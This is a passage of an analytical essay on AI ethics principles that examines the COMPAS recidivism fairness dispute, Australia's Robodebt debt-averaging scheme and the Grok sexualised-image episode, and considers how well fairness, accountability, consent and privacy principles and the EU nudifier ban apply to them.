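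The harm of a false positive also depends on how officials use the score. If a county jailed every flagged defendant for 30 days and released everyone else, defendants who had no new arrest would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail if they were Black and 7 days if they were white, based on ProPublica's error rates. Officials elsewhere use scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A false positive may benefit the defendant in that case, so the same error rates would need a different moral assessment.

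The mathematics also does not explain why prevalence differed. ProPublica measured new arrests, and many offences never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 60% of each group had reoffended, but police had arrested 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the records would show the same prevalences they did, 51% and 39%. This example is hypothetical, but arrest records alone could not rule it out. If it were true, a tool that was fair by either side's measure would have overstated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

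*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that racial profiling influences prior arrests, which criminal risk assessment tools often use as a risk factor. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a tool in Catalan prisons, warns that training on new arrests can reinforce bias through feedback loops. For example, a person with a high score may receive closer supervision, which makes another arrest more likely. That arrest then seems to confirm the score.

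ProPublica's prevalence figures also contained an error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing mistake had raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it also changes PPV but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The last open question is whether to score people at all. Without COMPAS, judges would still have to predict who is dangerous, and Chouldechova cites a large literature finding that statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professionals. That is a good argument for using a tool if courts are going to jail people on predictions anyway, but it does not show that they should. Someone who believes it is wrong for the state to jail an unconvicted person because similar people reoffended would object even if every error rate were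 equal across groups.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recidivism scoring as a high-risk use and sets requirements for it, including accuracy and robustness. Deman (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* that the Act is suited to regulating bias as a technical matter, but that judging whether a result is discriminatory remains a task for existing equality law. On this reading, even if a developer complied with the Act's technical duties, a court would still have to decide whether a difference in error rates was justified.

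### Fairness as an essentially contested concept

In 1956 the British philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concept" for ideas such as democracy and social justice, whose proper use people dispute endlessly and with good arguments. Such a concept expresses approval and has several parts, which people rank differently, and each side knows that others use the concept differently. Disputes over these concepts involve more than ambiguity. Two people using "bank" in different senses stop disagreeing once they notice, but ProPublica and Northpointe understood each other's measures and kept arguing, because each thought its own was the one that mattered for calling a tool biased.

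Fairness fits this description well. It includes both treating equal risks equally and not making one group bear more of the mistakes. Some opinions about fairness are still better than others. Anyone who thought that equal PPV would bring equal error rates was wrong, and nobody can now reasonably demand that Northpointe deliver both while prevalence differs and its predictions are this weak. The mathematics has narrowed the disagreement to one about how to treat people.

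### The same principles in different places

Other principles also vary in meaning, even where no theorem forces a choice between the meanings. *Situated ethics* (Mager, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2025) argues that people in different places understand privacy, accountability and transparency differently, and that designers and governments need to learn these local meanings before applying the principles. It draws on an international project whose main report, *Narratives of Digital Ethics* (Wendehorst, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2024), used 75 interviews with experts in 28 countries.

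The report describes privacy in some traditions as protection for the individual against intrusion. In more collectivist traditions, people may ask how respecting someone's privacy helps that person contribute to the community. Accountability and transparency also vary. The British government's data ethics framework calls for public oversight of officials and published information about their projects. Principles from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance instead make people who work with Indigenous data responsible for sharing how its use supports Indigenous peoples' self-determination and collective benefit. A county that put COMPAS's error rates on its website would be transparent in the British sense, but a standard like the Alliance's would also require it to show the communities it scores how the scores benefit them.

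The same report also gives evidence that these differences should not be overstated. Its researchers had expected regions to emphasise different values, but in interviews they found that core values such as justice, dignity and privacy were remarkably consistent. Interviewees from different regions disagreed more about what threatened those values and who should protect them. The interviews were in English and may have favoured a small circle of international experts, so they could have missed deeper disagreement. *Understanding AI and power*, which studied AI practitioners, also found differences within regions. Some practitioners in South America described AI mainly in technical terms, while others emphasised its political and historical setting.

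Mager and colleagues want communities to help design AI systems and policies, but they do not conclude that each culture should decide for itself what is ethical. They keep universal human rights as a limit, so that nobody can excuse discrimination or abuse of power as a cultural value.

People in a single country may also endorse a principle without using it to judge cases. In *Potential for Harm and Privacy Are Top AI Ethics Concerns*, Grassini, Taha Mamsheli and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 300 UK adults. Participants rated the importance of five principles (fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and avoiding harm), then judged how ethical six uses of AI were. They strongly endorsed all five principles, and judged medical diagnosis the most ethical use and autonomous weapons the least.

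But how strongly people endorsed a principle did not predict how they judged the scenario designed to match it. A positive attitude to AI in general was a better predictor. Grassini and colleagues suggest that people combine several concerns when they judge a case, which is plausible. The study may also have been unable to detect a connection. If nearly everyone rates a principle as very important, the ratings differ too little to predict anything, and a sample of 300 could miss a weak connection. Either way, a county could learn very little about whether its residents would accept COMPAS from a poll showing that the public supports fairness.

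### What the principle of fairness can still do

Defenders of principles can reply that a principle may be useful because it raises a question, even if it does not answer it. Before 2016, few people had asked whether risk scores were fair. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 risk assessment methods in 2013, and Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of American studies on whether the scores were racially biased. A county that took fairness seriously would at least have asked for figures on racial bias. Wendehorst and colleagues similarly describe global principles as a common denominator that people must then translate for each setting.

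This is a good defence if someone is required to answer the question. A county could specify its fairness principle by stating which error rates it will compare, how large a gap it will tolerate, who decides and how a defendant can challenge a score. Amsterdam made one such choice when it picked a fairness measure for a welfare project. The requirements would still conflict, but defendants would know which kind of equality they had been denied and whom to ask why.

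Of the six findings, this case most clearly supports the finding that the principle was unclear. Most AI ethics documents are later than the COMPAS scores, so the case tests a general principle of fairness, not a text that bound Broward County. Such a principle covers racial differences in error rates, so there was no gap in what it covered, but it does not determine which rates should be equal. Nobody can therefore say whether the county followed it without first choosing a measure. If fairness means equal error rates, the county did not follow the principle. If it means similar positive predictive value (PPV), the county roughly did, but harm may still have occurred, since 805 Black and 349 white defendants received higher-risk scores and had no new arrest. ProPublica's counts do not show how many of them stayed in jail because of the score.

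Fairness also conflicted with another principle, the prevention of harm, because a court that releases more people to avoid false positives will also release more who reoffend. The conflict between PPV and error rates is different because both are requirements of fairness, and the six findings have no separate category for conflicts within a single principle. It is harder to argue that the fairness principle worked. Concern about fairness led ProPublica to examine the scores, but its reporters could do so only because Florida's open-records laws gave them access to the data.

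## Robodebt: social facts lost when debts were calculated automatically

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used tax records to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits, under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The COMPAS dispute was about which kind of equality fairness required. Robodebt leaves less room for such disagreement, because the government has conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts it calculated only by averaging a person's income. People still disagree about why it happened and whether better principles for automated systems would have prevented it.

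### From a tax record to a debt

Entitlement to Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, which pays the benefits, while employers report pay to the Australian Taxation Office. Before the scheme, staff at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, investigated mismatches between the two by hand, at a rate of about 20,000 files a year according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes the procedure that replaced this work. With some detail from other sources, it went as follows:

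1. The department matched the two sets of records, going back as far as the 2010–11 financial year.
2. If the figures differed, it sent the person a letter that mentioned the difference and asked them to confirm or update their income.
3. The person had to explain the difference. A lawyer quoted in LSJ, an Australian law journal, said that this effectively moved the burden of proof from Centrelink to the recipient. An honest recipient might need payslips from a job they had left five years earlier.
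4. If the person did not reply, or sent too little, the department spread the tax-office figure evenly over the fortnights it covered. It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that amount in each one.
5. The department treated the difference as a debt. It took repayments from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used debt collectors.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year and truthfully reports no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Robodebt's calculation spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 for each one, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, her calculated entitlement drops by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights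 this produces a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The real benefit rules were more complicated, but averaging caused the same kind of error.

Another worker might have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hidden it from Centrelink while claiming benefits in half of those fortnights. He really would owe A$5,850. The two tax records show the same total, so no calculation based only on that total can distinguish the honest claimant from the dishonest one. That requires knowing when each was paid, which averaging discards. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone on benefits all year who earned A$200 in every second fortnight, and reported none of it, would owe A$650. Their average would be A$100 a fortnight, so they would appear to owe nothing.

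Uneven earnings are common among people who need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the official inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method suits few people outside standard full-time work. It suits students especially badly, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Human Services found in 2014, before the scheme began, that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from relying on an average alone.

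### The people affected and the money

By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Over the life of the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach's judgment. When officials recalculated debts from actual earnings, they found that some people, unlike the warehouse worker, owed at least as much as the government had collected.

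The government later refunded money it had collected and settled a class action. The settlement was about A$112 million, which the government paid out in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The A$1.2 billion in the headline of The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter': Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) also includes refunds and cancelled debts.

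In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. Compensation accounts for A$475 million of this, including A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered. Those who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. People who answered the letter and had their debts worked out from their own income details receive nothing.

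Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had died by suicide after they were pursued for debts under the scheme. The inquiry knew of a third death and was confident that there had been others, though nobody could reliably count them. The 2026 settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt had materially contributed.

### What officials knew

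The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, made 57 recommendations. It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that said the proposal would need a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed.

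Further warnings followed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of Human Services in January 2017, but this had no effect on the scheme. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging alone was not enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal, but it continued averaging. When the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, first asked for the 2014 advice, officials at Social Services withheld it. They later supplied the advice along with a false account of how Human Services had dealt with their concerns. In September 2019 the department received an opinion on averaging from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, but the government did not stop the practice until November.

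Some of the scheme's designers may have made an honest mistake. Two officials who helped develop it in 2014 had misread a section of the law that permits averaging in limited circumstances, and the Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that their version was unlawful. In 2021 the judge who approved the first settlement thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Commission later published documents that led to a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. The parties settled, so Beach did not have to decide that claim, but he thought the case for it was stronger from 2017 onwards.

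### The five abstraction errors

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe how a calculation can produce injustice even if the arithmetic is correct. In computer science, abstraction means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. They argue that this doesn't work for fairness, which is a property of whole institutions such as courts, not of the tools inside them. They identify five errors, which they call traps. They were writing for researchers who try to make machine learning fair, whereas Robodebt ran on rigid business rules (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*), so some of the traps fit it better than others.

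The framing error is to leave out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair. For example, a developer might guarantee that a risk score produces no racial disparity above a certain size, but the guarantee may fail if judges follow the score only some of the time. Robodebt fits this closely because it relied on recipients to correct a false average, so the accuracy of a debt depended on whether the person replied. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, far more than the share assumed in the budget. A person who was homeless or severely depressed might not have replied even if they had a perfect answer.

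Portability, the error of moving a method to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold, describes Robodebt at least as well. Before 2015, staff seldom averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular. An average is close to actual income in those cases. Robodebt applied averaging to people whose working patterns the department knew almost nothing about.

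Formalism means treating a formula as the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness, which people dispute and which depends partly on procedure. Robodebt fits this description only partly, because there was no deep dispute about what "income in a fortnight" meant, and averaging got it wrong. But whether someone has a debt that the state may collect depends on procedure, because the state needs evidence before it demands the money. Even a recipient who turned out to owe exactly the amount calculated by averaging had received an unlawful demand.

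The ripple effect is the way a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Robodebt changed behaviour, in that the online system failed so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries. But the values were already there in January 2015, months before the scheme started, when Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Selbst and colleagues also discuss managers who use new technology to strengthen power they already have, which is closer to what happened here.

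Solutionism, the failure to consider that the best answer may not involve technology, fits Robodebt least well. Staff ran the process manually in the scheme's first year, and the department's use of averaging had already risen sharply before the online system opened in July 2016. The government wanted savings, expecting A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt, and automation was a cheap way to get them. Someone could still have asked whether the department should pursue old discrepancies at all when it could not afford to check them properly.

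Selbst and colleagues define each error as a failure to model, understand, account for or recognise something. That is a good description of the officials who misread the law in 2014, but a poor one of those who knew about the legal advice and hid it from the Ombudsman.

### Australia's principles applied to the case

The Australian government published the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) on 7 November 2019, twelve days before it announced an end to debts based only on averaging. The eight principles are wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, contestability, and accountability. An extract reproduced by the critic Clarke shows that the original page described them as voluntary and aspirational. Nobody could have followed them in 2015, but they can still be used to test whether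 a typical set of principles would have identified what was wrong.

The accountability principle calls for outside review of systems that significantly affect people's rights, and for giving oversight bodies "timely, accurate, and complete information". Officials instead misled the Ombudsman. The privacy principle is the closest match for the income averaging itself, because it requires inferences from data to be "sound and assessed in an ongoing manner". Inferring a fortnightly wage from a yearly total was unsound, and the department had figures showing this. But an official worried about false debts would be unlikely to look for guidance under privacy.

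Other principles are less decisive. The reliability principle says that systems should operate "in accordance with their intended purpose". Robodebt failed if its purpose was to find real overpayments, but succeeded if its purpose was to apply the averaging rule to every unexplained discrepancy. The contestability principle requires a timely way to challenge a system's use or outcomes. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. But the principle does not cover the most important issue in this case, which was what an agency must do about everyone else's debts after it loses an appeal.

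The eight principles also have two possible gaps. They do not include a requirement that a decision have a lawful basis, although according to the original page they were meant to complement existing regulation. A program that divides a total by 26 also counts as AI only under a broad definition, so an agency could have argued that the principles did not apply.

The Australian Government has since extended the principles to its own work through its *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider firmer measures: a legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear path to review and published algorithms, and a body with the power to audit them. The government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.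 An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that the legal framework and the audit body still did not exist. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that even the reforms under discussion do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

### Whether a principle was missing

A rival reading is that Robodebt has little to teach AI ethics. The software carried out its instructions, the policy was unlawful, and lawyers had warned the officials responsible, so no new ethical principle was missing. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, supports part of this reading when she says that "it is not the machine that failed" but human judgement about what the machine could do.

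The scheme's history strongly supports this reading. Staff were already averaging incomes on a large scale before the online system existed. In early 2017 the Minister for Human Services added a manual step before any calculation by averaging. This did not help much because the person doing that step had to apply the same rule, and the department went on raising unlawful debts for more than two years.

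But automation still mattered. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". At the scheme's height, the department sent out more notices in a week than the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year. If staff had applied the same unlawful rule to only a few thousand people, it would have done much less harm.

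UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a research centre that made a submission to the Commission, argued that its criteria for trustworthy automated systems would have prevented the harm if officials had applied them. That is plausible, but these officials did not follow binding law or their own lawyers' advice, so they seem unlikely to have applied voluntary criteria. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) adds that the scheme departed from the Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions. This tends to support the rival reading, because it shows that government already had norms for this kind of work.

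The rival reading goes too far if it reduces the breach to illegality. Suppose Parliament had changed the law in 2015 to permit averaging, as Social Services had said would be necessary. The warehouse worker would still have received a bill for A$5,850 that did not match anything she had done. To object, she would need a moral principle, such as that a government should not take money from people based on a guess, or that whoever claims a debt should have to prove it. Both principles are much older than AI, so the rival reading is right that no new principle was missing, but they are moral principles as well as legal ones.

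### The six findings

The strongest finding is that officials broke older principles of benefits law and public administration. It is only hypothetical that they also broke the eight AI principles. The reliability principle was also unclear, because how it applies depends on how an official describes the system's purpose. Coverage is a smaller problem, since the AI principles would cover most of what went wrong, provided that Robodebt counted as AI.

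Robodebt involved little apparent conflict between principles. Checking each person's fortnightly earnings would have cost more, so accuracy did compete with savings, but saving money is not one of the eight principles. According to AIhub, the scheme ended up costing the government a net A$565 million, even before the second settlement.

The manual step added in 2017 is the closest example of the finding that people followed a principle and harm still occurred. It provided some human oversight, which is part of the accountability principle, but left averaging in place. Recipients who sent in their payslips are a less clear example. The department used their real earnings, as it should have, but some told the court they still went through "pain and anguish".

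The older principle that courts can review government actions did eventually work. In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated the debt within days and tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. But her case led government lawyers to recommend getting senior legal advice on the whole scheme, and the Solicitor-General's opinion ended the practice that November.

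## Sexualised images made with Grok: the same output, harmless or abusive

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, make sexualised pictures of real people on a very large scale. Elon Musk owns X, and his company xAI developed Grok. An Australian official could have checked a Robodebt demand against the recipient's payslips, but an altered photograph is harder to check because the same picture can be a joke, a shopping aid or an attack on the person in it.

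### The editing feature and the people in the pictures

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes how a user could choose a picture of someone online and type an instruction such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". Grok posted the results on X.

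Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the people depicted included Swedish deputy prime minister Ebba Busch, American politician Kamala Harris, and singers such as Taylor Swift. Users also altered pictures of children, including an everyday selfie. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk at first joined in by reposting images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

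### How researchers measured the scale

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised. That suggests a total of about three million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which suggests about 23,000 overall. Because the sample is large, the sampling error on the 65% is only about one percentage point. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000.

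The New York Times (2026) separately analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model identified images containing women, another classified them as sexual or not, and the newspaper checked a selection by hand. It estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This is compatible with the Center's higher figure, which also includes men and children and covers eleven days.

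Both counts measure what the images looked like. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center's definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, and the Center did not examine the original photographs or prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Musk's picture of himself would have counted if it had been in the sample. Yet OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes all three million images as non-consensual. Most of them may well have been, but the Center's method could not show it. This caveat does not apply to the figure for children, because a child's consent would not make the image acceptable.

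### What X and the regulators did

X first responded by warning its users. At the start of January, its Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on editing pictures to undress people. That month X also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

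These measures did not remove what Grok had already posted. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the image.

Several countries banned Grok, starting with Indonesia and Malaysia. In Britain the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, Ofcom called X's new restrictions a "welcome development" but kept the case open, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began a separate inquiry.

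Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for making the same images. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. Many one-to-one chatbot conversations fall outside the Act.

The British case has moved slowly. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request made in January, confirmed that Ofcom had issued no notice of contravention to X or xAI. Ofcom has since narrowed the inquiry to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X broke those duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before any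 final decision. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

### Why identical images can differ morally

Suppose a woman called Ines uploads a holiday photograph to a shopping site to see how she would look in a swimsuit, and only she sees the result. A stranger then uses Grok to make the same picture from the same photograph and posts it under something Ines has written about her work. Her former partner sends a copy to her employer. That copy may do more damage than the stranger's post, even though fewer people see it. The stranger and the former partner have both wronged Ines, but the shopping site has wronged nobody. The picture is identical in all three cases, so inspecting it could not distinguish them. The cases differ in whether she agreed, who sees the picture and why someone sent it.

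It also matters who is shown. Musk chose to joke about himself when he shared a picture of himself in a bikini, but a similar picture of a woman in politics adds to abuse that falls mainly on women. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. "Associated with" includes pages that only link a member's portrait to an image-making tool, but all eight members with altered sexual images still online were women.

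Ines is also neither Grok's customer nor its user. The user gets what he asked for, so the episode would count as a success by measures of customer satisfaction. He has accepted terms of service, but she may not have an account. Charging for the feature may have made users easier to trace, but it gave her no say in what they made. The framing error that Selbst and colleagues describe applies here, because a designer who considers only the user and the software leaves out the person in the photograph.

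### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy, contextual integrity, that can explain what went wrong between Ines's post and the stranger's. She thought that dividing information into public and private did not match what people object to. In her theory, each social setting has its own norms for how personal information should flow. *Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2025) uses the theory to argue that AI ethics neglects norms that professions already have. Mussgnug explains that, under the theory, a new practice that breaks established norms is a prima facie violation. Established norms deserve some trust because they often reflect long experience. But they can also be harmful, and a new practice may be justified if it serves the values of the setting better.

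In Nissenbaum's theory, a norm about information has five parts, which the table applies to Ines's photograph.

| | Ines posts her holiday photograph | The stranger posts the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | Ines | Ines |
| Who sends it | Ines | The stranger, using Grok |
| Who receives it | Anyone on X | Anyone on X, including readers of her post |
| What it conveys | How she looked on holiday | A sexualised body presented as hers |
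| On what terms | She chose to share it | Nobody asked her |

Under contextual integrity, Ines still has a claim to privacy over a photograph she has posted. The audience is much the same in both columns, but the sender, the content and the terms have changed. People who post holiday photographs expect others to look at them and perhaps comment, not to remake them as sexual images. If "public" and "private" were the only categories, the stranger could argue that Ines had given up her privacy by posting the photograph.

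The theory fits less well in two respects. First, it concerns flows of information, and the altered picture contains no true information about Ines's body, though viewers may still treat it as being about her. Second, the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake, so part of the wrong is degradation, which is hard to describe as a misdirected flow.

Contextual integrity also depends on the norms a setting happens to have. If enough people on X came to treat undressing strangers in photos as ordinary banter, anyone who did so would be following a local norm. Nissenbaum could reply that this norm defeats X's purpose as a place for conversation, since many women would stop posting. That is a good reply, but it relies on values such as equality and dignity to settle who should be able to take part. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what is wrong than as a substitute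 for the principles that condemn it.

### Whether the principles were already clear

A defender of principles could say that this theory was unnecessary, because consent and the avoidance of harm both plainly condemn publicly undressing a stranger in an image, and the two principles do not conflict here. OpenAI and Google already block requests to show a person naked, although users can get around the blocks, according to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. X added technical restrictions 16 days after launching the feature, and on this account its failure was to launch without them.

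This is convincing for the worst images. A safeguard also doesn't have to be as sensitive to context as the moral judgement behind it. Grok could not verify whether Ines had agreed, but xAI could have made it refuse every sexualised edit of a real person's photograph. Ines would then have lost her swimsuit preview on Grok, but that loss is small compared with the harm avoided.

The defence is weaker on who had to act, because "avoid harm" is consistent with both X's first statement, in which it held users responsible, and its later restrictions, in which the company itself acted. The principles also leave some cases open. Busch did not need to consent to a cartoon mocking her policies, and someone might claim that a swimwear picture of her was satire too. Lawmakers had to decide how much of this material to ban.

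### From consent to a narrow ban

The European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act on 19 November 2025, before X launched the feature, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Members of the European Parliament later proposed adding a ban on "nudifier" systems. Lawmakers and member states agreed on a ban in May 2026, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) calls global outrage over Grok. Nudifier apps had been causing scandals for years, but Köver credits Grok with the biggest wave of public attention, which probably increased political support for the ban.

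The ban applies from 2 December 2026, as announced in European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the rule in either of two cases:

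- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

A person or organisation using the system (a "deployer") breaks the rule only if their purpose is to make such material. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, with narrow exceptions for activities such as police investigations and safety testing.

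The ban is a specification written into law. A provider can no longer respond to foreseeable misuse only by threatening its users, which settles the question X's first statement left open. Violations can cost up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. The Commission supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, which would include Grok on X.

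### What the ban leaves out

The ban's biggest omission is the kind of picture that made Grok notorious. The regulation's preamble excludes realistic, partly nude images if the intimate parts are covered and nobody is engaged in sexually explicit activity. The ban therefore doesn't cover many bikini edits of adults, however much they humiliate the person shown. The Center counted swimwear and nudity together, so its total of three million can't be used to estimate how much of the episode the ban would have prevented.

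The ban also does not cover edits to an existing intimate image that do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown. The preamble's examples include changing the background and adding a text heading. Someone could take a real intimate photograph of Ines, change the background to her office and add her name as a heading. The new context would make the picture far more damaging, but the edit would not count as manipulation under the ban.

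The ban depends on whether the person consented to the making of the image. If Ines agreed to an image for her partner and he later posted it, she would have to rely on another law. The AI Act does not treat people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers, so the ban would usually not apply to the stranger either. The Act leaves in place criminal law and national rights to image, privacy and dignity, which may cover both cases.

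Models that anyone can download raise a different problem, because if someone removes the safeguards from one, an authority has to find that person. Köver explains that the law treats the altered model as a new system and holds whoever altered it responsible. This avoids blaming the original developer for every misuse, which is a concern of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

Enforcement has barely begun. On 3 December, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep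 such apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover "gateway" sites as well, which lead visitors to nudifier tools without making images themselves. They found gateway pages for 22 members of the Parliament.

### The six findings

The best-supported finding is that the principles of consent and harm avoidance were not followed. Any ordinary reading of them rules out a public tool that undresses strangers in images on request, and X was able to restrict the tool once it chose to. The principles were also unclear about who had to act and how to treat partly clothed images. The EU has settled the first question more fully than the second.

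Whether a principle covers these images depends on its wording. A privacy principle that protects only true personal information would not cover a fabricated body, but a dignity principle would. The ban conflicted somewhat with freedom of expression, though the conflict is slight for a private person like Ines. The regulation acknowledges this conflict and resolves it by limiting the ban to realistic images of identifiable people.

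Transparency is the clearest example of a principle that was met without preventing harm. Grok posted the images itself, so viewers could usually tell that an AI had made them. EU law has also required labels on deepfakes since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but a label does not remedy the lack of consent.

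There is less evidence that a principle worked. Consent has had legal force against the makers of these tools only since 2 December, and most of the popular sites were still open the next day.

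## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a project that followed the principles and was withdrawn

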